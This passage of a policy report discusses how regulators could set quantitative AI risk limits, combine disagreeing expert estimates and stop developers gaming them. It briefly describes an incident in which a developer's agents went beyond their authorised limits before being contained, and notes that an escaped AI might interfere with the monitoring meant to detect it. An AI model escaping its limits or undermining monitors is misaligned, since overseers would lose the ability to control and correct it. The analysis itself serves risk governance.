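The breach was at most a partial loss of control, because OpenAI and Hugging Face contained the agents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses "loss of control" only for cases where an AI system has gone so far beyond its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the outcome.

Murray and colleagues expected their method to extend to loss of control, because it too involves an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm. SaferAI's researchers have since said they are taking a very different, more qualitative approach to it.

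The change is reasonable because loss of control has no baseline without AI and no past cases of the full disaster. Analysts therefore can't count events or tell what fraction of the possible paths they have covered. Jackson and colleagues point out that loss of control also lacks an agreed catalogue of steps like the one SaferAI used to break cyberattacks into parts.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is also more error-prone here. If four safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 cases. But if there is a 1% chance that the AI system can recognise and evade all four, the chance of total failure is about 1%, or 100 times as high. A criminal can also defeat several defences with one skill, but an AI system that has escaped its limits might interfere with the monitoring meant to detect it.

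The regulator's $250 million reserve for unmodelled harm does not solve this. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of $10 trillion in damage adds $10 million to expected harm, which fits within the reserve, but a one-in-10,000 chance adds $1,000 million, which uses up the regulator's entire limit. A regulator could not determine from current evidence which probability is closer to the truth.

Leaving out loss of control also creates a legal gap, because California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both address it (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). A developer would therefore need a separate rule for it alongside the basket. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes borrowing a method from intelligence agencies, which watch for agreed warning signs of an event they cannot forecast precisely. Someone would still have to decide which signs call for action,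 and RAND finds no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

### What a partial total can prove

A basket of scenarios that omits much of the risk can still show that an AI model exceeds a limit. Suppose the three scenarios for another AI model add $500 million, $400 million and $300 million a year, before any scaling up to account for omitted scenarios. The total of $1,200 million is already over the regulator's limit of $1,000 million, and better estimates of the share of the risk these scenarios cover, or newly discovered scenarios, could only raise that total.

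This argument holds under three conditions:

- The scenarios do not overlap, and the estimates use the same baseline, period and types of harm as the limit.
- The omitted scenarios do not reduce the total. If the regulator limits net harm, and the AI model also helps defenders prevent $300 million of losses elsewhere, the net figure is $900 million and the model passes.
- The estimates are not too high. If safeguards stop 30% of the added harm, $1,200 million becomes $840 million, which is also under the limit.

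The last condition is the hardest for SaferAI's current models to meet, because they assume fixed defences and unrestricted access, which both push their estimates up. An analyst who wants to prove that a limit has been exceeded should therefore assume strong defences and effective safeguards, and use the low end of the experts' ranges. If the total still exceeds the limit, the developer will have little basis for disputing it.

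Proving that an AI model meets the limit requires the opposite assumptions, plus an upper bound on everything the analysts left out. The raw total of $140 million in the original example would therefore not justify a release, even though it is far below the limit.

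## What to do when estimates disagree

Even when a scenario clearly belongs in the basket, two competent teams can model it and get estimates on opposite sides of the limit. The regulator should find out why the estimates differ before combining them with a standard formula, because averaging only makes sense for some disagreements.

### Why reviewers of one model differed

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a model that uses six inputs to estimate the yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic. The inputs include the number of people with the means, the share of them who could synthesise a virus and the share who would try. Six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong track records entered their own numbers into the same model.

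Some reviewers disagreed about an input. Four thought people with technical degrees were less likely than others to become terrorists, and two thought they were more likely. Others had doubts about the model's structure. The model treats evading the police and succeeding in the laboratory as separate steps, but one reviewer found them too intertwined to estimate separately. Several reviewers used the option to give a final estimate that differed from the product of their inputs.

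Respondents were also confused about what one question meant. In a survey that accompanied the report, they estimated how likely it was that any known virus could start an epidemic if someone released it, and the answers clustered near both extremes. Some of those who were more than 95% sure cited the strains behind past pandemics, which would not necessarily cause a new one today. Many were unsure whether to allow for public health measures. Righetti gave the survey little weight, which seems right, since an average would have combined answers to different questions.

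If people have understood the question differently, the organiser should reword it and ask again. If two teams modelled separate scenarios, their estimates don't conflict and the analyst should add them. Disagreement about the structure of the model is harder to deal with, because two models may have no inputs in common. The analyst can then combine only their final results, or build a larger model that includes both accounts. Disagreement about an input is the easiest to deal with, because someone may be able to measure that input.

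### How large the disagreement was

Righetti compared a world without AI help to one in which AI has passed two tests. To pass the first, AI must add ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise a dangerous virus. To pass the second, it must help them produce attack plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory. The ranges below run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and the figures assume no new safeguards.

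| | Righetti | Median of the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, without AI help | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, with AI help | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Deaths a year, without AI help | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
| Deaths a year, with AI help | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The central estimates differ by less than a factor of two, but Righetti's range for the chance of an epidemic with AI help spans a factor of almost 90. At first sight, the experts agree with each other but are all very unsure.

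The estimates agree less than the table suggests. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, which may have pulled their answers towards his. He accepted this risk to get better-informed reviews. For several inputs, some reviewers' ranges did not overlap at all, but this isn't visible in the table because it shows only the medians of the reviewers' lower and upper ends. For example, if three people gave ranges of 0.01–0.1%, 0.1–1% and 1–10%, the medians would give a range of 0.1–1%, which is the second person's range. Pooling the three distributions would give a range of about 0.015–6.5%, if each is log-normal (symmetrical on a logarithmic scale).

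The 14,000 figure is the median of Righetti's simulation, although he calls the figures in the last two rows expected deaths. The average is higher because a few very high results pull it up. A log-normal distribution that roughly fits his percentiles has an average of about 60,000 to 80,000 deaths a year. A regulator with a limit on expected harm should use the average, so the choice between median and average matters even when there is only one estimate.

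### Three models and one limit

Suppose a regulator forbids the release of any AI model with more than a 2% yearly probability of causing over $1 billion in damage. Three teams study the same AI model and scenario, and put the probability at 0.2%, 1% and 6%.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.2 + 1 + 6) ÷ 3 | 2.4% | No |
| Geometric mean | Cube root of 0.2 × 1 × 6 | 1.06% | Yes |
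| Median | Middle estimate | 1% | Yes |
| Mean weighted 50:30:20 | (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 1) + (0.2 × 6) | 1.6% | Yes |
| Highest estimate | Largest of the three | 6% | No |
| 90th percentile | Smallest estimate with at least 90% of the weight at or below it | 6% | No |

All six rules use the same evidence, so the decision depends entirely on which one the regulator has adopted.

The arithmetic mean has the strongest theoretical justification. If each team is equally likely to be right, then over 3,000 such releases one would expect 2 disasters from the thousand where the lowest estimate was right, 10 from the thousand where the middle one was, and 60 from the thousand where the highest was. That is 72 in 3,000, or 2.4%. The drawback is that one high estimate can put the mean over the limit. The 6% estimate alone adds two percentage points, so the mean would fall to the limit only if both other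 teams estimated zero.

With n estimates, the geometric mean is the nth root of their product. It is a good measure of the middle of the estimates when errors multiply, so that a team is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. But it would predict only 32 disasters in the 3,000 releases. It is also very sensitive to low estimates. If the first team had answered 0.0002% instead of 0.2%, the geometric mean would have fallen from 1.06% to about 0.11%, while the arithmetic mean would barely have moved. A single estimate of zero makes the result zero. A developer that wanted a low result would only need to find one very optimistic team.

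The median limits the influence of any single extreme estimate, even one that happens to be right. If the 6% estimate were 60%, the median would still be 1%. The median can also change sharply when there are few estimates. A fourth estimate of 5% would raise it from 1% to 3% and reverse the decision.

Using the highest estimate protects against a danger that only one team has noticed, but the rule gets stricter as more teams take part. Suppose an AI model is safe, but each team has an independent 10% chance of wrongly estimating its risk as above the limit. With three teams, the chance that at least one does so is 27%, and with ten it is 65%. Developers would then have a reason to commission as few studies as possible.

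The last rule applies the limit to an upper percentile, so that the regulator can be, say, 90% confident that the true probability is acceptable. On Righetti's figures, AI help would meet a 2% limit at the median but fail it at the 95th percentile. This rule accounts for uncertainty, but it also rewards overconfidence, because an unjustifiably narrow range helps a product pass. If a team widens its range after learning of a new complication, it can push the product over the limit even though its best estimate hasn't changed.

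### Weights from past accuracy

The 50:30:20 weights need a basis. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), a review of methods, traces the general idea to the "opinion pool", a weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probability distributions. The best-known way of choosing the weights is Roger Cooke's classical model, which bases them on the experts' performance. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe it as treating each expert as a statistical hypothesis to test.

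The organiser asks experts "seed" questions from their own field, to which the organiser knows the answers or soon will. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each answer. On 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the 50th, nine between the 50th and the 95th, and one above the 95th. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were accurate would do at least this badly by chance. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62. An expert with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores about 0.0001, because half the true answers fall outside the 90% ranges.

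The second score, informativeness, is higher for narrower distributions. The weight is the product of the two:

weight ∝ calibration × informativeness, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off

Informativeness varies much less than calibration, so an expert cannot make up for bad calibration by giving precise estimates. Experts also don't rate themselves. *A commentary on "How to interpret expert judgment assessments"* corrected critics who thought that a study of sea-level rise had weighted experts by their self-rated confidence, when it had used Cooke's scores.

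Experts need some test because fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate, according to Colson and Cooke (2018) in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that weighting experts by performance did better than weighting them equally in 32 of those studies.

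That success rate was measured on the same seed questions that set the weights, and Colson and Cooke acknowledge that testing on new questions is rarely possible. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes the same objection to an earlier set of 45 studies, and adds that success was measured by Cooke's own score, which may have favoured his method.

Performance weights do less well when tested on new questions. In a simulation with eight experts and 20 seed questions, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) found that choosing the cut-off to maximise the combined score gave almost all the weight to one or two experts. On new questions, these weights were little or no better than equal ones. Weights set without that optimisation reduced forecast error by 13% to 19%. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) combined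 computer models and human judgement to predict the course of an epidemic. Performance weights improved the computer models' combined forecasts of US deaths under one way of handling missing forecasts, but did not improve the human group's.

The small number of seed questions is another weakness. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, whereas studies often use about ten.

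Modest weights that leave every credible team with some influence are safer than concentrated ones. In the three-model example, weights as concentrated as those in the simulation could be 90:10:0, which would give a combined estimate of 0.28% and exclude the 6% estimate. That might be correct if the third team had a terrible record. But a record on common ransomware would be weak evidence of which team is right about rare disasters, and there is no record for AI-enabled biological attacks.

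### How SaferAI pools its experts

SaferAI uses equal weights. Because Murray and colleagues base each run of their simulation on one randomly chosen expert, the combined results form an opinion pool:

pooled distribution = (distribution of expert 1 + … + distribution of expert n) ÷ n

Taking all the inputs to a calculation from the same expert avoids the error that can come from averaging each input separately. Suppose one expert expects 10,000 attempts with a 1% success rate, and another expects 1,000 attempts with a 10% success rate. Both expect 100 successful attacks. Averaging each input separately gives 5,500 attempts and a 5.5% success rate, or about 303 successful attacks, which is about three times what either expert expects.

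The mean of an equal-weight pool is the arithmetic mean of the experts' means. Anyone who compares SaferAI's expected harm with a limit is therefore in effect using the arithmetic mean, which one high answer can raise sharply. If eight experts expected $50 million in damage and a ninth expected $2 billion, the pooled mean would be about $267 million.

One expert could also largely determine an upper percentile. With nine experts, each supplies 11% of the runs, so if one expert's distribution lies entirely above the others', the 90th percentile falls inside that expert's range. With 20 experts, each would supply only 5%, and the same outlier would have little effect on the 90th percentile.

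Weighting experts equally also keeps their mistakes in the combined estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that one of the nine human experts gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. A facilitator who notices such answers can ask the experts about them, which seems better than keeping the answers without comment or giving those experts less weight.

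Weighting experts by their stated confidence would not have helped, because some who disagreed with the group were no less confident. The researchers checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's also gave wider ranges. The correlation averaged 0.38, ranging from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

Cooke's weights might help more, and seed questions would be a small addition because Murray and colleagues already give their experts simple calibration exercises. These questions could also test simulated experts. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's method to groups of language models and found that equal averaging worked well when all the models were strong but became fragile when unreliable ones were added. However, no set of weights could remove an error common to all of SaferAI's simulated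 experts.

### Arguments for choosing a rule

People who favour the highest estimate or an upper percentile usually argue that releasing a dangerous AI model is worse than holding back a safe one. That is often true, but the risk limit may already allow for it. Suppose a release brings $40 million a year in benefits and a disaster costs $2 billion on average. The benefits equal the expected harm when the annual probability of disaster is 2%, which is a reason to put the limit there. The regulator should then refuse the release if the probability is 2.4%, where the expected harm is $48 million, and allow it at 1.6%, where the expected harm is $32 million.

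If a disaster would instead cost $10 billion, the break-even probability falls to 0.4%. The regulator should then lower the limit to 0.4%, and all the averages in the example would exceed it. Keeping the limit at 2% and inflating the estimate might lead to the same decision, but nobody could tell how much caution had gone into it. A regulator who lowers the limit and also inflates the estimate counts the same caution twice. Using a higher estimate is easier to justify when analysts have reason to think the estimates are biased low, for example because the teams left out rare extreme losses. Even then, it is better to correct the models if anyone knows how.

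The weights should also reflect whether the teams worked independently. If the teams that answered 0.2% and 1% used the same incident database and the same assumptions about attackers, their estimates are closer to one opinion than two. Giving the pair half the total weight makes the weights 25:25:50 and raises the mean to 3.3%. If the teams that answered 1% and 6% had shared the database instead, the weights would be 50:25:25 and the mean would be 1.85%, which is under the limit. An analyst should therefore ask each team where its numbers came from before averaging them.

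Whether to decide now or wait depends on what the regulator could learn by waiting. If the regulator gives each team equal credence, the figures above put the expected value of release at minus $8 million ($40 million in benefits less $48 million in harm), so it would refuse and get zero. But a study might show which team is right. The regulator would then release the AI model if the risk were 0.2% or 1%, for a gain of $36 million or $20 million, and refuse if it were 6%. The average gain across the three cases, counting refusal as zero, is about $18.7 million. A study that costs less than this, including the cost of the delay, is worth doing. If no feasible study could tell the three estimates apart, waiting would add cost without improving the decision.

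A regulator has to choose a formula for combining estimates before seeing them, and the arithmetic mean is the most defensible default for a limit on probability or expected harm. The estimates can be weighted equally unless there is a relevant track record or some of them clearly duplicate each other. The regulator should also publish the separate estimates, since a combined estimate of 2.4% could come from three teams that nearly agree or from three that differ by a factor of 30.

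### Making the choice of rule matter less

A regulator can sometimes find a decision that is acceptable under every rule.

The simplest way to try to resolve the disagreement is to add a safety margin. If the regulator halves the working limit to 1%, the weighted mean of 1.6% and the geometric mean of 1.06% now fail, but the median, at exactly 1%, still passes. The margin changes the point at which the rules disagree but doesn't remove the disagreement. Margins are most useful against small errors of a known size, but here the teams' estimates differ by a factor of 30.

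A staged release does better. Suppose the developer first limits access to a group of vetted customers small enough to cut the risk to a third. The estimates fall to about 0.07%, 0.33% and 2%, so even the highest meets the limit. This assumes that risk falls in proportion to access, which may fail if the most dangerous attackers are also the best at passing as honest customers. The developer must also be able to withdraw the AI model, so the first stage cannot be releasing the weights for download.

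The developer should not expect to learn much from the absence of a disaster. Even on the highest estimate, the chance of one during three months of restricted access is only about 0.5%, so there would almost certainly be none whichever team was right. Useful evidence would have to come from more frequent events, such as attempts to misuse the AI model or attacks that failed at a late stage.

The best option is usually to find the input behind the disagreement and test it. Suppose that the three teams used these inputs:

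| Estimate | Serious attempts a year | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that a success costs over $1bn | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Middle | 2 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| High | 4 | 10% | 15% | 6% |

An analyst can replace the high team's inputs with the low team's, one at a time. Changing the number of attempts lowers the high estimate from 6% to 3%, and so does changing the chance of success. Changing how destructive a successful attack would be lowers it to 0.8%, so the teams disagree mainly about that input. Another month of testing the AI model against simulated networks would therefore do little to resolve the disagreement, even though that is what evaluators are best equipped to do.

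Suppose instead that a study of past attacks and victims' recovery times estimates the last input at 5%. If all three models use that figure, their estimates become 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and all six rules allow release. If the study finds 15%, the estimates become 1.5%, 3% and 6%, and all six rules forbid release.

Murray and colleagues propose a similar way to find the most influential disagreement. They expect to find it first among quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, because these have no natural ceiling, whereas a probability cannot exceed 100%. Their nine human experts did differ much more on quantities than on probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI model became more capable.

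### The social cost of carbon

US agencies faced a similar problem when they had to put a price on climate damage. In 2010 a federal working group set a "social cost of carbon", the damage in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Agencies were to use this figure when weighing the costs and benefits of new rules. The group ran three climate-economy models, DICE, PAGE and FUND, with the same five projections of growth and emissions. It gave every model and projection equal weight and pooled the results.

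With future damage marked down by 3% a year (the discount rate), the models averaged about $28, $30 and $6 a tonne, and the pooled average was about $21. The median of the three would have been $28 and the geometric mean about $17. The discount rate mattered more than the choice of model or averaging method, since the pooled average was about $5 at a rate of 5% and $35 at 2.5%. The group published the pooled averages at all three rates, along with the 95th percentile at the 3% rate, about $65, to represent the possibility of much worse damage.

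Critics objected that the average hid the reasons for FUND's low figure. They also pointed out that the three models relied on old and overlapping studies of climate damage, so they were not independent sources of evidence. In 2017 the US National Academies recommended splitting the calculation into modules for economic growth, climate, damage and discounting, so that specialists could update each one.

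The Environmental Protection Agency adopted this approach in 2023. It used one set of growth projections and one climate model, and took an equal-weight average only across three estimates of damage, where experts still disagreed. Its central figure was $190 a tonne for emissions in 2020, largely because of a lower discount rate and newer research on damage. In January 2025 an executive order disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates.

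The modular repair would suit AI risk well. Teams could agree on common figures for the number of criminal groups and the usual cost of an attack, and keep rival estimates only for the effect of AI. The original practice of pooling whole models is a weaker precedent, because the social cost of carbon is a price, and a 20% error in it makes many rules look slightly better or worse. In the three-model example, a 20% error could change the decision from refusing a release to allowing it.

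### Earthquakes at nuclear sites

In the 1980s, two teams estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States, one at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for the NRC and the other at the Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies fund. Their medians were fairly close, but Livermore's means were often much higher, in large part because one of its experts on ground shaking had given very high figures. The choice between a mean and a median therefore mattered a great deal, as it did in the three-model example.

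The NRC and other bodies set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to resolve the problem. In 1997 the committee concluded that many of the difficulties came more from how the teams had questioned their experts and combined the answers than from the science.

SSHAC prescribes a procedure instead of a formula. Experts first act as proponents, who argue for a particular model and expose it to challenge. They then act as evaluators, who must weigh all the models fairly, including their own. An integrator (one person or a small team) is responsible for a final distribution that captures the centre, body and range of informed opinion. Equal weights are a natural result if the discussion has gone well, but the integrator can choose others and must explain why. Outside reviewers observe the whole process. There are four levels of study, and the most demanding take several years.

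The committee originally asked integrators to represent the views that the wider "informed technical community" would hold if it had done the study. People found this hard to apply because nobody can question a hypothetical community, and it could be read as an instruction to count how many experts held each view. The NRC's 2012 guidance changed the target to the range of "technically defensible interpretations", which puts the focus on whether the evidence supports a view rather than on who holds it. Critics of a large Swiss study that used the procedure had also complained that it let expert opinion widen the range of estimates when earthquake records could have narrowed that range.

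Much of this would work for AI. SaferAI's experts already discuss their first estimates before revising them, and separating the roles of proponent and evaluator would take little extra work. An integrator who had to explain the 6% estimate in writing would probably discover that it depended on the damage per attack. The main obstacle is the timetable, because a frontier AI model may be obsolete by the end of a three-year study, whereas the hazard at a reactor site hardly changes in that time. Regulators could run the full procedure once for the parts of a risk model that change slowly, such as the number of attackers and the damage they cause, and use a much shorter version to estimate how much risk each new AI model adds.

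## Who sets the limit, builds the models and checks them

A regulator who has settled on a limit and a rule for combining estimates still depends on the people who supply the numbers. The final answer rests on four decisions, and a different person could make each of them:

- how much harm is tolerable
- which risk models enter the basket
- how analysts scale up and combine the results
- whether a given AI model passes

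In the example with three categories, the AI model failed because its estimated harm was $800 million a year and the regulator had only $750 million available. A company that controlled any one of the four decisions could have made the model pass. It could have raised the limit by $50 million, left out fraud, claimed that the power-grid scenario covered 12% of its category instead of 10%, or granted itself an exception. Having someone else set the limit therefore achieves little if the company still makes the other decisions.

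### How much harm is tolerable

At present, developers mostly set the limit themselves, through the capability thresholds in their own frameworks. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". One reason to agree is that much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, also leave the tolerable level of risk to policymakers and democratic deliberation.

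Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and organisations focused on AI safety have taken over the judgement of how much risk to accept, which belongs to democratic institutions. Their main concern is military AI, where they think talk of an arms race with China has lowered safety standards, but the argument applies to any release that puts the public at risk. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered probabilistic risk analysis and held that the technologist's role in a democracy ends with quantifying the risk.

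By that standard, SaferAI may build risk models, but neither SaferAI nor a developer may decide which results are acceptable. This separation is hard to maintain because measuring risk also involves value judgements. Suppose one fraud takes $50,000 from a single pensioner and another takes $50 from each of 1,000 people. A limit on total damage treats the two as equal. Starr described another way of counting, in which disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. Someone has to choose how to count harm before the modelling starts, so the public has a stake in how analysts build the basket as well as in the limit.

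Starr also associated autocracies with treating social cost as proportional to expected harm, which makes the decision "rather automatic". A regulator can partly meet this objection by building other values into the limit. For example, Koessler and colleagues mention that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for vulnerable groups, such as those in schools, hospitals and prisons. A regulator could also limit the risk to each individual, but that would not be enough by itself. Starr suggested an upper bound for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the risks of everyday life, which would allow 34,000 deaths a year across 340 million Americans.

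Khlaaf and Myers West present the safety limits of older US industries as largely the result of broad democratic deliberation. A non-systematic review by Koessler and colleagues suggests instead that most regulators copied limits from other industries or countries, and that few weighed costs against benefits systematically. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that agreeing on limits through deliberation can take years or decades, while developers release new AI models every few months.

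In the meantime, companies will accept some level of risk every time they release an AI model. An interim limit from a regulator, with an expiry date, seems better than letting companies choose the level themselves. If there is no such limit, one that a company sets and publishes is better than one it never states.

Legislators might find it easier to agree on two limits than on one. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between such limits, many industries require companies to reduce risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. If an AI regulator set the two limits at $1 billion and $100 million a year, a developer whose AI model added $600 million a year of risk could release it only after making every reasonable reduction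 in that risk.

### Lessons from five industries

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. National regulators often require risk modelling in such industries, and international bodies often write the standards for it. All five industries combine probability estimates with pass-or-fail requirements. For example, an aircraft manufacturer must show that a plane can still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely such a failure is.

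The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, relies most heavily on such requirements. For certification, it requires measurements or test results and rejects probabilistic estimates because nobody can verify them. It also separates design, control of materials, and construction and testing, so that people can check each independently.

No current estimate of harm from AI misuse would count as evidence under SUBSAFE's rules. But an AI regulator could still combine both approaches by requiring a developer to estimate the harm and also to show, for example, that it can cut off all access to an AI model within an hour, or that a hired team cannot steal the model. These tests would provide some protection even if the estimate were badly wrong.

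Touzet and colleagues go further and argue that the probability of some extreme harms must be proven to be zero. They accept that nobody can currently prove this, because developers train AI systems instead of assembling them from parts they understand. Tests in other industries don't establish a probability of zero either. For example, a plane that can climb after losing one engine may still lose both.

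Touzet and colleagues outline one possible division of work, in which developers build and run the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with a tolerance set in advance. Since governments know more than developers about attackers, the regulator could give all developers the same figures for attackers and damage. Developers would then control fewer of the inputs, and different companies' estimates would be easier to compare.

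Bank regulators already let many banks use internal models to work out how much capital they need, but the models gave widely differing results. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, agreed on a floor. A bank's own figure for its risk-weighted assets cannot count as less than 72.5% of the figure from standard formulas. An AI regulator could set a similar floor. If a simple public model estimated the harm at $1,000 million, the developer's own estimate could not count as less than $725 million. A floor limits what a company can gain from clever modelling, but it is unfair to a company whose product is much safer than the formula implies.

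*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson et al.) describes a workshop where some participants wanted developers to produce at least the baseline risk models, and outside evaluators to check, challenge or extend them using independent information. An organisation that provides services to a developer should not later audit that developer. Participants pointed to insurers and to Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation, as partial examples to follow.

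They also discussed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which brings together results from many independently developed models. Such a body could choose the scenarios for a basket and decide how to combine the estimates. But the climate panel works by consensus, which lets governments press for milder conclusions, and AI companies would have similar reasons to do so. A small expert body would work faster but might struggle to gain the public's trust or get the information it needs. As a compromise, a broad body could review the basket every year while a small panel judges each release.

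### How a company could get a convenient answer

A company does not have to falsify anything to bring an estimate under the limit.

| Move | Invented example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a scenario | Leaving out fraud cuts the total from $800 million to $600 million | Keep the last estimate in the total until the regulator approves the removal |
| Change the weights | Moving three rival models from equal weights to 40:35:25 cuts the combined probability from 2.4% to 1.93%, under a 2% limit | Fix the weights before anyone sees the estimates |
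| Choose a favourable indicator | Using the lowest of five benchmark-based estimates turns $900 million into about $690 million | Name the benchmarks in advance and report every result |
| Raise the limit after the result | Raising the available amount from $750 million to $800 million lets the AI model pass | Apply a new limit only to later AI models |

The choice of indicator may be the hardest of these to notice. Suppose five benchmarks are equally good, but each gives an estimate that is typically about 20% too high or too low. The lowest of the five estimates will then be about 23% too low on average, even though every score is genuine.

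Fixing the rules in advance would prevent most of this. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue for setting the limit early, because companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that their risk was acceptable. Jackson and colleagues write that thresholds registered in advance will probably need simpler and more repeatable risk models. These models would lose some detail, but that seems a small loss when many of the inputs are guesses.

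But fixed rules become outdated. After the Hugging Face breach, analysts had good reason to add a scenario in which a developer's own agents escape. A company should therefore be able to change its risk models, as long as it reports the results under both the old and new versions. If new data raised the ransomware scenario's share of its category from 20% to 25%, the category estimate would fall from $300 million to $240 million, and the total from $800 million to $740 million. Reviewers would see from both totals that the decision now depends on this one change, and could examine the new data closely.

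A public log could record each change with its date, reason and effect. Participants in the workshop wanted a system that tracks every assumption and the evidence for it. They generally thought that updates should happen when there is new evidence, such as a new kind of attack or the release of a much more capable AI model, and not just on a fixed schedule. The log would also show whether the changes tend to go in one direction. If increases and decreases were equally likely, the chance that at least 18 out of 20 changes would lower the estimate would be about one in 5,000. Such a pattern wouldn't prove manipulation, since the first estimates may have been deliberately cautious, but the company should have to explain it.

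Outside replication can reveal biased choices that don't appear in any log. A second team would receive the scenario and the AI model, but not the developer's estimate, and would make its own. However, the result is only as independent as the team, and a company that cannot tie payment to a particular finding can still hire a more lenient evaluator next time. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues suggest studying random assignment of evaluators.

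There is some evidence from pollution control that audits work better when companies don't choose or pay their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. Measuring smoke from a chimney is much easier than checking an estimate of cybercrime, so this approach may work less well for AI.

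### How much to publish

Critics can challenge a risk model's inputs only if they can see them, but a good model of an attack also shows where attackers usually fail. The danger of publishing this information depends on the type of attack. Ransomware gangs already know roughly how often they succeed, so they would learn little from published estimates of their success rates. For biological weapons, a beginner could use the same kind of detail to work out which step to get help with.

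Workshop participants supported tiered disclosure. The public would get the main findings, while trusted technical bodies would also get detailed scenarios and numerical inputs. They thought a risk model's structure might often be more useful to share than its individual values, which can be more sensitive. For biological risks, even the structure may reveal too much.

A company can prove that it has not changed a secret rule by publishing a cryptographic hash of the document before testing begins. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different code. An auditor who has the document can later recalculate the code and check that it matches the published one, while outsiders learn nothing about the contents. A match would not show whether the rule was a good one.

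Companies also have legal reasons for secrecy, because a developer that writes down how its product could kill people may be creating evidence for a lawsuit. Participants suggested safe-harbour rules to protect companies that report a danger in good faith before they have a remedy. The protection should cover reporting the danger but not releasing the AI model anyway, or companies could use a report to escape responsibility. Participants also wanted a trusted third party to collect such information, and cited the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. That system grew out of companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators.

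### Five developers and one limit

A limit on each company does not limit the total harm from all of them. If five developers each cause the full $1,000 million a year they are allowed, the total can reach $5,000 million. The total may be much lower if their products are substitutes, because a criminal who can choose among five similar AI models won't commit five times as many crimes. Suppose each AI model would add $800 million of harm on its own, but all five together add $1,000 million. Adding the separate estimates would give $4,000 million, four times the combined harm. The regulator therefore needs an estimate for the whole market as well as one for each company.

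One option is a shared limit of $1,000 million on the combined harm from all companies. This controls the total but does not determine which companies must cut back when the limit is reached. If the first few companies use up the whole amount, a newcomer with a safer product may be unable to enter the market.

The regulator could instead give each developer a separate allocation of $200 million. A developer would then know in advance how much of the overall limit it may use, but the regulator has to decide how much of the harm to attribute to each one. Judged alone, every AI model in the example adds $800 million of harm and exceeds its allocation, even though the five together exactly meet the overall limit. A fairer method is to average the harm each AI model adds over every possible order of release. Economists call this average the Shapley value, and for five identical AI models it is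 $200 million each. The allocation must also cover all of a company's products together, or the company could get a larger total allowance by splitting one release into several.

A third possibility is to count only what a release adds to what is already available. The first AI model in the example adds $800 million, and each of the other four adds $50 million. This method reflects what refusing the fifth release would achieve, but it doesn't limit the total. If each release may add up to $100 million, 40 releases that add $50 million each would all be allowed, for a total of $2,000 million. Companies would also have a reason to wait for a competitor to go first.

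The right baseline could therefore depend on the decision. To set the overall limit, the regulator should use the total harm from all developers, measured against a world without AI, because otherwise the permitted harm keeps growing. The harm added by a single release is more useful for deciding whether to hold back that AI model. If one of the five developers withdraws, its users switch to the others and the harm falls by only $50 million. If all five add the same safeguard, the harm could fall by far more, so a regulator who finds the total too high should usually require safeguards from all of them at once.

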